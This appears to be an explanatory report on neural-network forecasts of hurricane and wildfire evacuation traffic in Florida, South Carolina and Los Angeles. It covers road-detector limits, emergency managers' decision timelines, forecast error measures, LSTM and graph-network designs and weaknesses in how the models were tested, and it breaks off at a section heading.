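# Deep-learning forecasts of evacuation and information demand in disasters, and how reliable they must be for emergency managers

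## What emergency managers need to forecast, and how early

Evacuation forecasts estimate, hours or days ahead, how many people will leave a threatened area, when they will go and which roads they will fill. Forecasts of information demand estimate how many people will phone, search the web or send messages for help and news. Emergency managers use both. They are the county and state officials who recommend evacuations, open shelters, staff telephone lines and coordinate traffic with the police and the highway department. *A Dynamic Graph Learning Framework for Network-Wide Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuations* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) puts the number of people who evacuated Florida's western coast before Hurricane Milton in October 2024 at about 5.5 million.

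Emergency managers have long relied on surveys, planning studies and traffic simulations, most of which analysts finish well before a storm forms. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on data from road sensors, weather services and social media, hoping to forecast evacuations as they happen. The usefulness of these forecasts depends on what they predict and how early managers have to make decisions.

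### Demand is not flow

Evacuation traffic can mean the number of people who decide to leave, the number of vehicles they take, or the number of trips those vehicles make. The ratio of people to vehicles varies. *Using Highways during Evacuation Operations for Events with Advance Notice*, a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) planning guide, notes that some families fleeing Hurricane Rita in 2005 took more than one car so as not to leave any behind, which added to the congestion. One car may also make several trips, such as going out for fuel and then fetching a relative before leaving town.

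Evacuation demand is the number of people or vehicles trying to leave in a given period, whether or not the roads can carry them. Traffic flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour. Information demand is the volume of calls, searches and messages from people seeking help or news. It does not necessarily rise and fall with evacuation demand or traffic flow, because a household that stays may have more reason to call than one that has left.

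Road detectors, the fixed sensors that count vehicles and measure their speed, record flow, which stops rising with demand once a road reaches capacity. Suppose a highway can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, and 4,500 an hour try to use it in one evacuation and 8,000 in another. After an hour, the first queue holds 500 vehicles and the second 4,000, but a detector just past the bottleneck counts 4,000 in both cases. It keeps counting 4,000 an hour while the queue drains, even if nobody new has set out. Low speeds are evidence that demand exceeds capacity, but they don't show by how much, and a detector records them only if it is in the queue.

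During the evacuation for Hurricane Floyd in 1999, the drive from Charleston to Columbia on Interstate 26 took 14 to 18 hours instead of the usual two and a half, according to *Best Practices for Road Weather Management*, yet the count never rose above 1,445 vehicles per lane per hour. It reached 2,082 when people drove home, with lanes reversed to help them. The return would have looked like the bigger movement to anyone judging by the counts alone.

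Detectors can also miss congestion if they are in the wrong place. During Hurricane Frances in 2004, 54 stations around Florida uploaded hourly data. Georgia reported a 20-mile backup on I-75, and callers described very slow traffic in Ocala, but the stations showed normal speeds nearly everywhere. FHWA's *Evacuation Operations*, part of an evaluation of a Florida traffic-monitoring project, suggests that the stations missed the congestion because they were away from the bottlenecks. Florida's network is much denser now, but Rafi and Hasan show that the number of working detectors falls sharply as landfall approaches and power and equipment fail.

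*Predicting Traffic Demand during Hurricane Evacuation Using Real-time Data from Transportation Systems* (Roy, Hasan and colleagues, 2021) adds up the counts from two detectors, one on I-75 and one on I-95, and calls the sum traffic demand. The sum actually measures flow, which is much the same as demand while traffic runs freely. Once a queue forms, a model can predict the flow exactly and still give no idea how many people are stuck behind the detector.

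### Who decides what, and when

The South Carolina Emergency Management Division (SCEMD) gives a timetable explicit enough to use in *Evacuation Decision and Response Timelines* (2026), which counts hours back from the start of the evacuation.

| Hours before the evacuation begins | Decision or step | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Put public phone-line operators on standby | SCEMD |
| 72 | Warn state troopers that they may have to deploy | Emergency traffic managers |
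| 48 | Order a medical evacuation, or not | Governor |
| 36 | Mobilize traffic personnel | Emergency traffic managers |
| 24 | Sign the general evacuation order, or not | Governor |
| 24 | Show evacuation messages on highway signs | Traffic and transportation agencies |
| 12 | Reverse lanes, or not | Governor |
| 6 to 3 | Announce the evacuation | Governor |
| 6 to 3 | Open the phone line | Public information staff |

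Nearly everything in the table happens before the evacuation starts, when the state's own detectors have recorded little evacuation traffic for a model to use. According to SCEMD's *South Carolina Hurricane Plan* (2026), the officials who advise the governor on lane reversals consider traffic leaving Florida and Georgia, the usual traffic on that date, how full the hotels are, how many people the order covers, and what share of them will probably comply. These are the inputs to a demand forecast. Staffing a phone line requires forecasting a different quantity, also one to three days ahead.

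In Florida, by contrast, county officials decide whether and when to evacuate, and the state coordinates them and controls the big highway measures. For years the main one was contraflow, which means reversing inbound lanes so that all lanes carry traffic out. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Contraflow Plan for the Florida Intrastate Highway System* (2005) required at least 24 hours' notice to the agencies involved. Crews would set out barriers before dawn, run the reversed lanes in daylight only, and retrieve the equipment before tropical-storm winds arrived.

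During Hurricane Frances, FHWA's evaluators watched officials make two contraflow decisions, both based on estimates of future demand. The governor had approved contraflow, if needed, on State Road 528, which runs from the coast to Orlando. Officials dropped the plan, without discussing current traffic, after the regional coordinator reported that evacuees were being steered to nearby shelters and that up to 10,000 cruise passengers might be driving toward the coast to reach their ships. For I-75 in Georgia, Florida's staff compared the day's traffic counts with the previous day's, saw demand leveling off or falling, and told Georgia, which did not reverse its lanes. The evaluators add that heavy demand lasted only about 24 hours in Hurricanes Frances and Charley, so managers who waited for detectors to show a need might have acted too late.

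Florida has since replaced contraflow with emergency shoulder use, which opens the paved shoulder as an extra lane, although the 2005 plan records little support for the idea among the state's own transportation districts. WUSF (2018), a public radio station, reported that activation follows an order from the governor, and that then-governor Rick Scott objected to contraflow partly because it slows utility trucks coming back in. According to FDOT's *Emergency Shoulder Use*, the shoulders can open by day or night, with far fewer officers and on shorter notice than contraflow; the state used them for hurricanes Irma, Ian and Milton. A six-hour forecast would have come too late for the old contraflow plan but might be early enough to open a shoulder.

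Managers can also stage an evacuation, clearing the most exposed zones first. Florida's counties staggered their orders during Hurricane Frances to reduce peak traffic. To plan this well, managers need to know how many people will leave and how soon after the order.

### Days for a hurricane, hours or minutes for a fire

South Carolina usually has several days' warning of a tropical cyclone. The state's Emergency Management Division (SCEMD) cites Gaston as an exception. The storm formed 140 miles offshore in 2004 and grew from a depression to a hurricane within 48 hours. In such cases, the state takes the same steps in whatever time remains.

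Wildfires often leave little time for warning. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) attributes this to rapid ignition and to shifting winds that make the spread hard to predict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that fires can enter neighborhoods with only minutes of notice, arrive before emergency alerts do, and cut off roads before residents can get out. The Camp Fire of November 2018 started in the morning and reached Paradise, California, a couple of hours later.

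NIST's *ESCAPE glossary* defines "ignition to activation" as the time from the start of the fire to the public alert that announces an evacuation order, and "ignition to safety" as the time from the start of the fire until the whole population is out. A forecast that depends on the fire's location can't begin before ignition, and it has to reach a manager early enough to change the order or the traffic plan. If the fire will arrive in two hours, a six-hour traffic forecast mostly covers the time after it arrives. A forecast ready within minutes could help, as could a set of forecasts that planners worked out in advance for likely ignition points. In its guidance on no-notice evacuations, FHWA similarly notes that the phase in which managers would normally gather information barely exists, so they have to do the work earlier.

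### Surveys, clearance times and simulation

The oldest way to forecast demand is to ask people what they would do. Their answers are used to estimate the participation rate, the share of residents who will leave. South Carolina surveyed its eight coastal-zone counties in 2023 and collected over 3,000 responses. Half of the respondents planned to evacuate for a major hurricane, but fewer than 10% for a Category 1 or 2 storm. About 43% did not know which evacuation zone they lived in, and 67% said an order from the governor would make them more likely to go. These surveys capture people's reasons, which road sensors cannot, but they record intentions stated in calm weather about a hypothetical storm.

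Planners use participation rates in clearance-time studies. Clearance time runs from when the first evacuating vehicle enters the road network until the last one reaches a designated point, and it includes the time people take to get ready. SCEMD's *Evacuation Zones and Clearance Times* (2026) used a traffic simulation called RtePM to run 189 scenarios. In the Charleston area, with zones A to E under orders, hotels full and no lanes reversed, clearance takes 59.1 hours if everyone complies and 33.8 hours if half of the residents do. Reversing lanes on I-26 shortens the 59.1 hours to 53.6, so an error in the participation rate can change the clearance time far more than the decision to reverse lanes.

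Participation can also decide whether reversing lanes is worth the trouble. With only zones A and B under orders and hotels full, the reversal saves 5.4 hours if everyone leaves and 0.4 hours if half the residents do. (With zones A to E it saves about five hours either way.)

HURREVAC, the federal software for hurricane evacuation decisions, applies these studies during a storm. FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) explains that the program combines the forecast arrival of dangerous winds with local clearance times. Suppose tropical-storm winds will reach Charleston in 72 hours. If planners expect 75% of residents in zones A to E to comply, the clearance time is 46.3 hours, so the evacuation must begin within 25.7 hours. South Carolina's governor signs the order 24 hours before the evacuation begins, which leaves less than two hours to decide. At 50% compliance, there are about 14 hours to decide. Texas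 A&M Stories' *Research collaboration helps Gulf Coast communities plan for the unpredictable* (2026) calls HURREVAC the primary software for decision-makers during a storm threat and describes 88 new scenarios for Southeast Texas that now feed into it.

Simulation moves virtual vehicles over a map of the real roads, which lets planners test a measure nobody has yet used, such as a new reversal route. But someone has to supply the departures as input. Rafi and Hasan object that these models rest on behavioral assumptions fixed in advance, and that recalibrating one for a new storm takes too much time and computing to be practical during the event. Roy and colleagues say that surveys are also hard to collect as a hurricane unfolds, and that ordinary traffic forecasts, which mostly look between five minutes and an hour ahead, are too short for an evacuation that lasts days.

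Both teams are proposing a replacement for the existing methods, so we should expect them to be critical of those methods. Their criticism is fair for traffic on I-75 on the second day of an evacuation, because a table of scenarios can't account for a crash or a change in the storm's path. It is weaker for clearance times, which a governor uses to decide when people must start to leave, because a six-hour traffic forecast can't be used to make that decision.

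### How to score a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts the flow past one detector for three hours.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed vehicles | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Forecast vehicles | 1,100 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Size of error | 100 | 100 | 600 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, (100 + 100 + 600) / 3, or about 267 vehicles an hour. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, √((100² + 100² + 600²) / 3), or about 356. It is larger because squaring gives the one big miss more weight. The mean percentage error divides each error by the observed value, giving 10%, 5% and 20%, and averages the results to about 12%. This percentage can be high even when the miss is small, because 50 vehicles may be half the traffic at three in the morning.

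R² is the share of the variation in the observations that the forecast accounts for. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors (380,000) divided by the sum of the squared distances of the observations from their average (2,000,000). Here R² is 0.81, which seems good even though the forecast missed a fifth of the traffic in the busiest hour. The score also depends on how much the traffic varies. If the observed flows had been 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100, errors of the same size would have given an R² of −18. Because highway traffic varies widely between night and day, a model can get a high R² largely by basing its forecasts on the time of day.

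A model's error should therefore be compared with that of a simple baseline, a forecast that needs no trained model, such as "the same as now" or "the same as this hour last week". An RMSE of 356 is a large improvement if the baseline's is 1,000, but the model isn't worth the effort if the baseline's is 350. Florida's staff used something close to a baseline in 2004 when they compared traffic on I-75 with the day before. These measures also don't show whether the forecast ran too high or too low, which may matter a good deal to a manager.

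A model that scores well on past data can still forecast poorly when conditions differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. A network trained on ordinary weeks learns commuting patterns, while one trained on a single hurricane learns that storm's path, its evacuation orders and the detectors that happened to be working. In Roy and colleagues' data, I-95 carried the heavier traffic when Hurricane Matthew threatened Florida's east coast in 2016. Irma looked similar at first, but its projected path moved west overnight on September 8, 2017, and the heavier traffic moved to I-75. A model trained only on Matthew's evacuation would have had no example of that change.

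## How the models turn traffic, weather and social-media data into a forecast

The main models for Florida's hurricanes and the Los Angeles fires share the same basic design. They take the last six hours of data from detectors on a set of highways and forecast the traffic flow past each detector for each of the next six hours. One part of the model processes the sequence of hours, and another passes information between neighboring detectors. An earlier paper, Rahman and Hasan's *Short-Term Traffic Speed Prediction For Freeways During Hurricane Evacuation* (2018), forecast speeds on I-75 during Hurricane Irma only 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead.

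### What goes in, and how old it is

Florida's highway detectors are microwave radars that report every 20 to 30 seconds. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Network-wide Dynamic Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuation*, Rahman and Hasan (2022) added up the counts by the hour for 806 detectors during Hurricane Irma. For each detector, their model receives the current flow, the time of day, and the average and spread of the flow over the previous day and the previous four-hour period. These statistics are its only record of anything more than six hours old.

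Detector data arrive quickly but are least reliable in heavy congestion, because the radars can miss vehicles in stop-and-go traffic. Rafi and Hasan add that Florida's sensors were not set up to count vehicles on opened shoulders. Researchers also clean the data, using the record of the whole event. They discard any detector with more than 20% of its values missing or more than 40% at zero, and treat flows above 2,500 vehicles per lane per hour as errors. A live system would have to judge each detector on its record up to that point, so it would work with messier data than the published tests did.

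The models also use the number of people under mandatory evacuation orders. Rahman and Hasan estimated this number by adding up census counts inside each evacuation zone. It peaked at about 3.4 million on September 8, 2017. People don't leave as soon as an order is issued, so the researchers delayed this input by 18 hours. They chose the delay by regressing traffic flow on the population under orders with different delays. At 18 hours, a larger population under orders was associated with significantly more traffic. Rafi and Hasan used the same delay for all 12 hurricanes in their data, although households may respond faster when a storm intensifies quickly.

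Because of the shift, at 10 a.m. on Monday the model receives the population that was under orders at 4 p.m. on Sunday. This input omits orders issued between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. on Sunday, even though they will add traffic during the next six hours if people take 18 hours to leave. Rafi and Hasan's hurricane model also receives the time elapsed since the order, which may partly make up for the omission.

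Somebody also has to find out when each order was issued. No single source had all the dates for Irma, so Rahman and Hasan looked some up in news articles and counties' social-media posts. Rafi and Hasan did the same for some of the 2024 storms. That is tolerable in research, but a live system would need counties to report their orders in a standard form as they issue them. Another input, the distance from each detector to the nearest evacuation zone, depends on the same information.

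Phone location data give a more direct view of who is moving. *Network Wide Evacuation Traffic Prediction in a Rapidly Intensifying Hurricane* (Rashid, Rahman and Hasan, 2023) used Facebook's counts of users who moved between small map squares during Hurricane Ian in 2022. The counts cover users with location services switched on, and Facebook compares the counts with a baseline from the previous 45 days. The squares are about 2.4 kilometers across at the equator, so the researchers combined them into larger districts to pick out longer freeway trips. The data came in two blocks a day, from 3 a.m. to 11 a.m. and from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m., with nothing overnight.

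The table shows the newest information a forecaster could have at 10 a.m. on Monday, even if every source delivered its data instantly.

| Input | Newest information at 10 a.m. Monday |
|---|---|
| Detector counts and speeds | The hour that has just ended |
| Population under orders, shifted by 18 hours | Orders in force at 4 p.m. Sunday |
| Facebook movements | The block that ended at 7 p.m. Sunday |
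| Hours to landfall | The latest official forecast, up to six hours old |

Social-media posts can be more up to date. Roy and colleagues combined traffic data with Twitter posts because people may write about leaving before they reach a detector. But Rashid and colleagues argue that Twitter's users don't represent the population and that filtering for relevant posts can add further bias. They also say that the posts are hard to turn into a variable for a traffic model, whereas the Facebook data are already counts of movements between places.

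### What better hurricane forecasts change

These models represent the storm mainly by the number of hours left before landfall. Rafi and Hasan's hurricane model also uses the distance from each detector to the projected landfall location. Researchers can calculate the hours exactly for a past storm because they know when it came ashore, but during a live storm the hours come from a forecast that can be badly wrong.

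Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, in October 2026, shows how much the choice of weather forecast can matter. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main conventional systems, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere, predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late and too far west. An evacuation model that relied on them would have used a time to landfall of at least 96 hours instead of 72.

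The National Hurricane Center began using the DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*), so an evacuation model can benefit simply by using the official forecast as input. The benefit could be substantial, because when the Louisiana Transportation Research Center (LTRC) simulated households' choices during Hurricane Ida, the two factors most in need of updating both depended on the storm and could come from live storm data.

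DeepMind's AI forecast was weaker on intensity, predicting Isaias's strength less accurately than the Hurricane Center's blend of several models. This doesn't directly affect Rahman and Hasan's model or Rafi and Hasan's, because neither uses wind speed or storm category as an input. The omission is surprising, given how much a storm's strength affected people's plans in South Carolina's survey. Storm strength can affect their forecasts only indirectly, through officials' orders and the traffic already on the road.

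DeepMind's methods also may not work as well for traffic, because its model learned from thousands of past storms, while the largest of these evacuation datasets covers 12.

### How an LSTM processes a sequence

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in two sets of numbers. The cell state, c, is its longer-term memory, and the hidden state, h, is the part of that memory it passes on at each step. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add, and how much of the result to pass on.

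The arithmetic can be shown with one number each for the input, hidden state and cell state, though real models use long lists of numbers. Rafi and Hasan's hurricane model, for example, has 512 in its hidden state. Suppose a detector's average flow is 2,000 vehicles an hour, with a standard deviation of 800. It has just counted 2,800, which is one standard deviation above average, so the input x is 1. The hidden state from the previous hour is 0.4, and the cell state is 0.5.

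In the first four rows of the table, the model calculates w·x + u·h + b, where h is the previous hidden state and w, u and b are weights it learned in training. It then applies either the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, or tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

| Step | Formula | w, u, b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f = σ(w·x + u·h + b) | 1, 0.5, 0.8 | σ(2.0) = 0.88 |
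| Input gate | i = σ(w·x + u·h + b) | 1, 1, −0.4 | σ(1.0) = 0.73 |
| New information | g = tanh(w·x + u·h + b) | 1.3, 0.5, 0 | tanh(1.5) = 0.91 |
| Output gate | o = σ(w·x + u·h + b) | 0.5, 0.5, −0.2 | σ(0.5) = 0.62 |
| New cell state | f × old c + i × g | | 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.91 = 1.10 |
| New hidden state | o × tanh(new c) | | 0.62 × tanh(1.10) = 0.50 |

The model repeats these steps for each of the six input hours, using the same weights each time. A final layer turns the last hidden state into a forecast. If that layer multiplies by 2 and adds 0.2, the result is 1.2 standard deviations above average, or 2,000 + 1.2 × 800 = 2,960 vehicles in the next hour. The real models have a separate set of final weights for each hour ahead, so they produce all six forecasts at once.

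If the forget gate had been 0.1 instead of 0.88, the model would have discarded most of what it had stored from earlier hours, and the forecast would have been about 2,770.

Training sets the weights automatically. The model makes forecasts for past hours, a program measures the average squared error, and an optimization method changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. Errors at busy detectors would normally dominate this process. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) avoids this in its model for the Los Angeles fires by measuring each detector's flow against that detector's own average and standard deviation, as in the example above.

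### How detectors exchange information

An LSTM that processes one detector at a time cannot use information about a traffic surge ten minutes up the road. A graph neural network adds this information by treating the highway as a graph, in which detectors are points and the stretches of road between neighboring detectors are links. An adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for each detector, records how strongly each pair is linked.

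Suppose A, B and C are consecutive detectors, and the links between neighbors have a weight of 0.5. Each detector also has a link of weight 1 to itself, so that it keeps its own information.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the model just added up the weighted values, detectors with many links would end up with the largest totals. To prevent this, models usually divide each entry by the square roots of the two detectors' row sums. The rows for A and B add up to 1.5 and 2, so the weight between them becomes 0.5 / √(1.5 × 2), or 0.29. Suppose traffic at A surges to 2 standard deviations above average while B and C stay at 0. B's new value is 0.29 × 2, or 0.58, so it reflects the surge before the extra cars arrive. C's value is still 0 because each round of this calculation moves information by only one link. The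 model multiplies the results by learned weights and passes them to the LSTM.

Researchers disagree about how to weight the links. In the Los Angeles model, Rafi and Hasan calculate each weight from distance as exp(−(d/s)²), where d is the distance between two detectors and s controls how fast the weight falls as d grows. They started with an s of 0.46 miles, the median distance between linked detectors. At that setting, a link between detectors 0.46 miles apart has a weight of 0.37, and a link twice as long has a weight of 0.02.

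Rahman and Hasan instead use travel time, which they recalculate from the speeds at the two detectors. For detectors a mile apart, the travel time is one minute at 60 miles an hour and four minutes at an average of 15. They apply a similar formula, with the standard deviation of travel times in place of s, and set any weight below 0.1 to zero. If that standard deviation is two minutes, the weight falls from 0.78 to 0.02 as the traffic slows, so the link is dropped. They reason that a detector's traffic affects its neighbor only if the cars can get there. But a car that needs four minutes still arrives well within the hour, so a model with hourly steps may be dropping links it could use.

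Rafi and Hasan's hurricane model uses the distance itself as the weight. As the equation is written, a detector two miles upstream gets more weight than a detector half a mile upstream, the reverse of the rule in their Los Angeles model. Dividing by the row sums may cancel much of this effect on a highway where each detector has only one upstream neighbor.

Rafi and Hasan's third model, described in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (2026), uses one graph based on distances and another based on travel times. It runs a separate graph network on each and learns how much weight to give the two results at each detector. It also uses records of crashes and other incidents, including how many lanes were closed and for how long.

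A second program was trained alongside the model to find out which inputs mattered. It blanked out one input at a time and earned a higher reward when the forecasts stayed accurate, so it learned to blank out the inputs whose loss reduced accuracy least. The inputs it blanked out least often therefore ranked highest. Past traffic flow came first, followed by other summaries of recent flow. The day of the week, the hours to landfall, the time of day and the population under evacuation orders also ranked fairly high, while incident records ranked low. Managers still can't ignore crashes. A crash can matter a great deal on ten miles of road for two hours and hardly change the average error across the state, and the detector counts may already reflect much of its effect.

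All three of Rafi and Hasan's models use a single round of exchange, so each detector receives information only from the ones right next to it. That is a short distance for an hourly forecast, since a car traveling at 60 miles an hour passes about 130 detectors in an hour if they are 0.46 miles apart. Adjacent detectors have usually counted much the same cars, which may be why removing the exchange raised the Los Angeles model's error by only about 6%.

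### Attention, and the gates that limit it

In the Los Angeles model, a Graph Transformer takes the place of the fixed weights. A transformer is a neural network that calculates, for each prediction, how much weight to give each piece of its input. It does this with a formula called attention. The model first multiplies each detector's data by learned weights to produce three lists of numbers:

- a query, q, which represents what the receiving detector needs;
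- a key, k, which represents what a neighbor has to offer;
- a value, v, which is the information the neighbor will pass on.

The key and the value also include the distance-based weight of the link. The model multiplies the query by the key, number by number, and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the two match. It divides this score by √32, because each list has 32 numbers, and then turns the scores of all the upstream neighbors into shares that add up to 1:

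share of neighbor j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all upstream neighbors

If two upstream neighbors score 1 and 0, their shares are 73% (2.72 / (2.72 + 1)) and 27%. The message to the receiving detector is the sum of the neighbors' values, each multiplied by its share. The model repeats this calculation with several sets of weights and averages the messages.

The shares change with current traffic, unlike a table of fixed distances. In Los Angeles, though, this flexibility made little difference. The network has 1,820 detectors but only 1,778 links, each running from one detector to the next along the road, so most detectors have at most one upstream neighbor. A single neighbor gets a 100% share whatever its score. Across most of the network, the attention formula therefore cannot vary the shares, and the useful processing happens in the gates that come after it.

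These gates deal with a real problem. Just upstream of a bottleneck, traffic may be at a standstill, while just past it the road is clear. If the model blends the two detectors' data, it gets a poor description of both places. So it calculates a number between 0 and 1, called β, from the detector's own data, the message from upstream and the difference between them. It then combines them as follows:

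result = β × own data + (1 − β) × message from upstream

Suppose a detector's own value is 0.2 and the message from upstream is 1.8. With β at 0.9, the result is 0.36, close to the detector's own value. With β at 0.2, the result is 1.48, which mostly reflects the upstream surge.

A second gate controls how much of this result reaches the LSTM. Rafi and Hasan set it to start at about 0.05, so early in training the model relies almost entirely on each detector's own data. Training opens the gate further only where information from neighbors reduces the error. The LSTM also receives the detector's original data and 16 learned numbers that describe its location. These numbers improved accuracy more than the exchange between detectors did. This is a drawback when an agency installs a new detector, because the model hasn't learned the numbers for that location.

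The model uses no information about the fires. Rafi and Hasan left out fire perimeters, evacuation orders and road closures because these may be late, incomplete or in a form that a live system can't read. The model can therefore respond to a fire only after the fire has changed the traffic. The LSTM still handles the sequence of hours, so attention applies only between detectors. A model built from transformers alone would also use attention across the hours, giving each past hour its own weight. None of the six alternatives Rafi and Hasan tested was of this kind, so their comparison doesn't show whether it would do better.

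### Keeping part of what ordinary traffic teaches

A network with hundreds of thousands of weights needs many training examples, but evacuations provide few. *Deploying scalable traffic prediction models for efficient management* (2024) notes that powerful hurricanes are infrequent in some regions. Rahman and Hasan had 2,148 hours of ordinary traffic data from the summer of 2017 but only 120 hours from the Hurricane Irma evacuation.

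They used transfer learning, which means training a model on plentiful data and then adjusting it on scarce data. The difficulty is that only part of what the model learns from ordinary traffic applies in an evacuation. Cars still take the same roads from one detector to the next, but the morning and evening rush hours may disappear. Rahman and Hasan's design has four parts:

1. The model trained on ordinary traffic receives data from the evacuation and produces its usual forecast.
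2. A separate LSTM processes the evacuation data: the time of day, the population under orders, the distance to the nearest evacuation zone and the hours to landfall.
3. A control layer uses the same evacuation data to calculate a number between 0 and 1 for each forecast.
4. An output layer multiplies the usual forecast by the control number and adds the evacuation part:

forecast = control × usual forecast + tanh(evacuation part)

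Suppose the usual forecast for 8 a.m. is 1.0, in scaled units, because the model has learned the normal commuting pattern. If the control number is 0.4 and the evacuation part adds 0.46, the final forecast is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.46, or 0.86. The model has removed more than half of the expected rush-hour traffic and added evacuation traffic.

The control number is never more than 1, so it can shrink the usual forecast but can't enlarge it. Any extra traffic in the forecast must come from the evacuation part, which tanh keeps below 1, or from the ordinary model's response to rising counts. The control layer also receives no traffic data, so if the orders, the time of day and the hours to landfall are the same, it produces the same number whether the highway is moving freely or blocked by a crash.

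Rashid and colleagues took a similar approach for Hurricane Ian and added the Facebook data. Officials ordered evacuations only two days before landfall, so the researchers had even less data, from just September 26 and 27. In both cases the adjustment greatly reduced the error, but it used data from the same evacuation the model was forecasting. Rafi and Hasan object that an agency can't count on having such data, or the time to retrain a model, during an evacuation. They trained their model on earlier hurricanes instead.

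### Rebuilding the graph when detectors fail

Training on several hurricanes is also difficult because the set of working detectors changes from storm to storm and from hour to hour. Rafi and Hasan's master map of five Florida highways has 2,412 detectors. About a third of the hourly records were missing from October 6 to 9, 2024, as Hurricane Milton approached, and just over half were missing on October 10, which they give as the day of landfall. A model that used only the detectors that never failed would have large gaps in its map of the highways.

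Their solution is to draw a new graph every hour. A program goes through each link on the master map and checks the detectors at both ends:

- If both are working, it keeps the link.
- If only the upstream detector is working, it searches down the road for the next working detector and links the two directly. The new link's weight is the sum of the distances it spans.
- If the upstream detector has failed, it drops the link, whether or not the downstream one is working.

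Say detectors A, B, C and D are in a line, with gaps of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 miles. If B and C fail, the program links A to D with a weight of 1.6.

The graph network can handle these changes because all its detectors share one set of weights, which works for any number of detectors. Rahman and Hasan's earlier model has a separate weight for each pair of detectors, in an 806-by-806 table, so it only fits the detector network it was trained on. The Los Angeles model keeps its links fixed during the forecast, and Rafi and Hasan list road closures and detector failures among the things it can't represent.

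To test the rebuilding, Rafi and Hasan picked one detector on I-4 at random and simulated failures just upstream of it during Milton's evacuation. With five upstream detectors missing for all six input hours, the average percentage error rose from 18.83% to 19.14%. They take this as a sign that the method holds up well. But a test on one detector can't rule out that its forecast never depended much on the detectors upstream, in which case losing them would do little harm however the program redrew the graph.

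Rebuilding the graph also doesn't replace the failed detector's missing measurements. The model makes forecasts only for working detectors, so a stretch of road that has lost power gets no forecast.

### Language models as simulated evacuees

Every model described so far needs traffic on the road before it can forecast much about an evacuation. Simulating households instead could produce a forecast before anyone has left. R-SEAT, a research center at the engineering college shared by Florida A&M and Florida State universities, is trying this with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its *Persona-Based Hurricane Evacuation Travel Demand Analysis to Support Transportation Planning* describes a project for rural communities in the Florida Panhandle. Researchers will survey households, sort them into representative types, and use a language model to simulate each type's decision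 about whether to evacuate. Planners will be able to test scenarios on a website and feed the results into existing evacuation models.

The project is still a plan and has no published results. If it works, it could supply the departures that traffic simulations need, early enough to inform a decision about an evacuation order. But the simulated households will be based on a survey, and people may not do what they say they would. The households will also be hard to test on past storms. A language model may have been trained on news reports about Hurricane Michael or Hurricane Ian, so it could reproduce what people did in those storms without being able to predict what they will do in the next one.

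## Models tested on the same disaster they learned from

Most early studies tested a model on the same disaster it was trained on. The high scores show that recent traffic, evacuation orders and the time left before landfall help predict the next few hours, but they don't show how the model would perform in the next hurricane. In at least one study, the test was also easier than it looks, because the training and test data covered nearly the same hours.

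*Short-Term Traffic Speed Prediction For Freeways During Hurricane Evacuation* found that an LSTM predicted speeds on I-75 during Hurricane Irma more accurately than a simpler neural network and two standard statistical methods. It predicted speeds only 15 minutes ahead, which is too little notice for almost any decision a manager has to make.

### Two highways, up to 30 hours ahead

Roy and colleagues extended the forecast horizon to between 1 and 30 hours. They used an LSTM to forecast the combined flow past their two detectors, training it on the first 80% of 716 hours of data and testing it on the rest. Hurricane Matthew supplied 263 of those hours and Irma 453. The Irma data cover almost 19 days, and an evacuation usually lasts two to five, so much of the data must describe traffic before people started leaving or after they had gone.

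The average error was 13% for forecasts one hour ahead. It rose to 25% at 15 hours ahead, using the four most useful inputs. Giving the model all ten inputs made the forecasts worse, as often happens when a network has few training examples.

The researchers measured how much each input mattered by shuffling its values and checking how much the error grew. Current traffic mattered most for forecasts up to about five hours ahead, and the time to landfall became increasingly important after that. Twitter posts were almost useless for forecasts up to 10 hours ahead but became important at 11 to 15 hours. At 15 hours, a model that used Twitter data instead of traffic counts had an error of 28%, lower than that of a model that used traffic counts alone.

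Roy and colleagues plausibly attribute this lag partly to the time it took to drive to the detectors, which were at the northern edge of the study area. But the "Twitter only" model also received the hour of the day and the number of hours to landfall, and the researchers didn't test a model with just those two inputs. Some of the "Twitter only" model's accuracy may therefore come from these time inputs rather than the Twitter data.

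They compared their models with a simple baseline, which predicts that traffic will stay the same as now. One and two hours ahead, the baseline beat every model that used only Twitter data. With the other inputs, only the LSTM and one older method, support vector regression, beat the baseline. The LSTM beat it by more at longer horizons, but the baseline is weak there. Twelve hours ahead, for example, it forecasts traffic at 2 a.m. from traffic at 2 p.m. A fairer baseline at that horizon would use traffic at the same hour the day before, which theirs does only when the horizon is exactly 24 hours.

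The study had data from two hurricanes, Matthew and Irma, but the researchers always trained the model on some of the storm it had to forecast. In one variation, they trained it on all of Matthew and part of Irma, then tested it on the rest of Irma. When they instead held back part of each storm, the forecasts were worse for Matthew, which they attributed to having less training data from that storm.

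### From ordinary traffic to an evacuation

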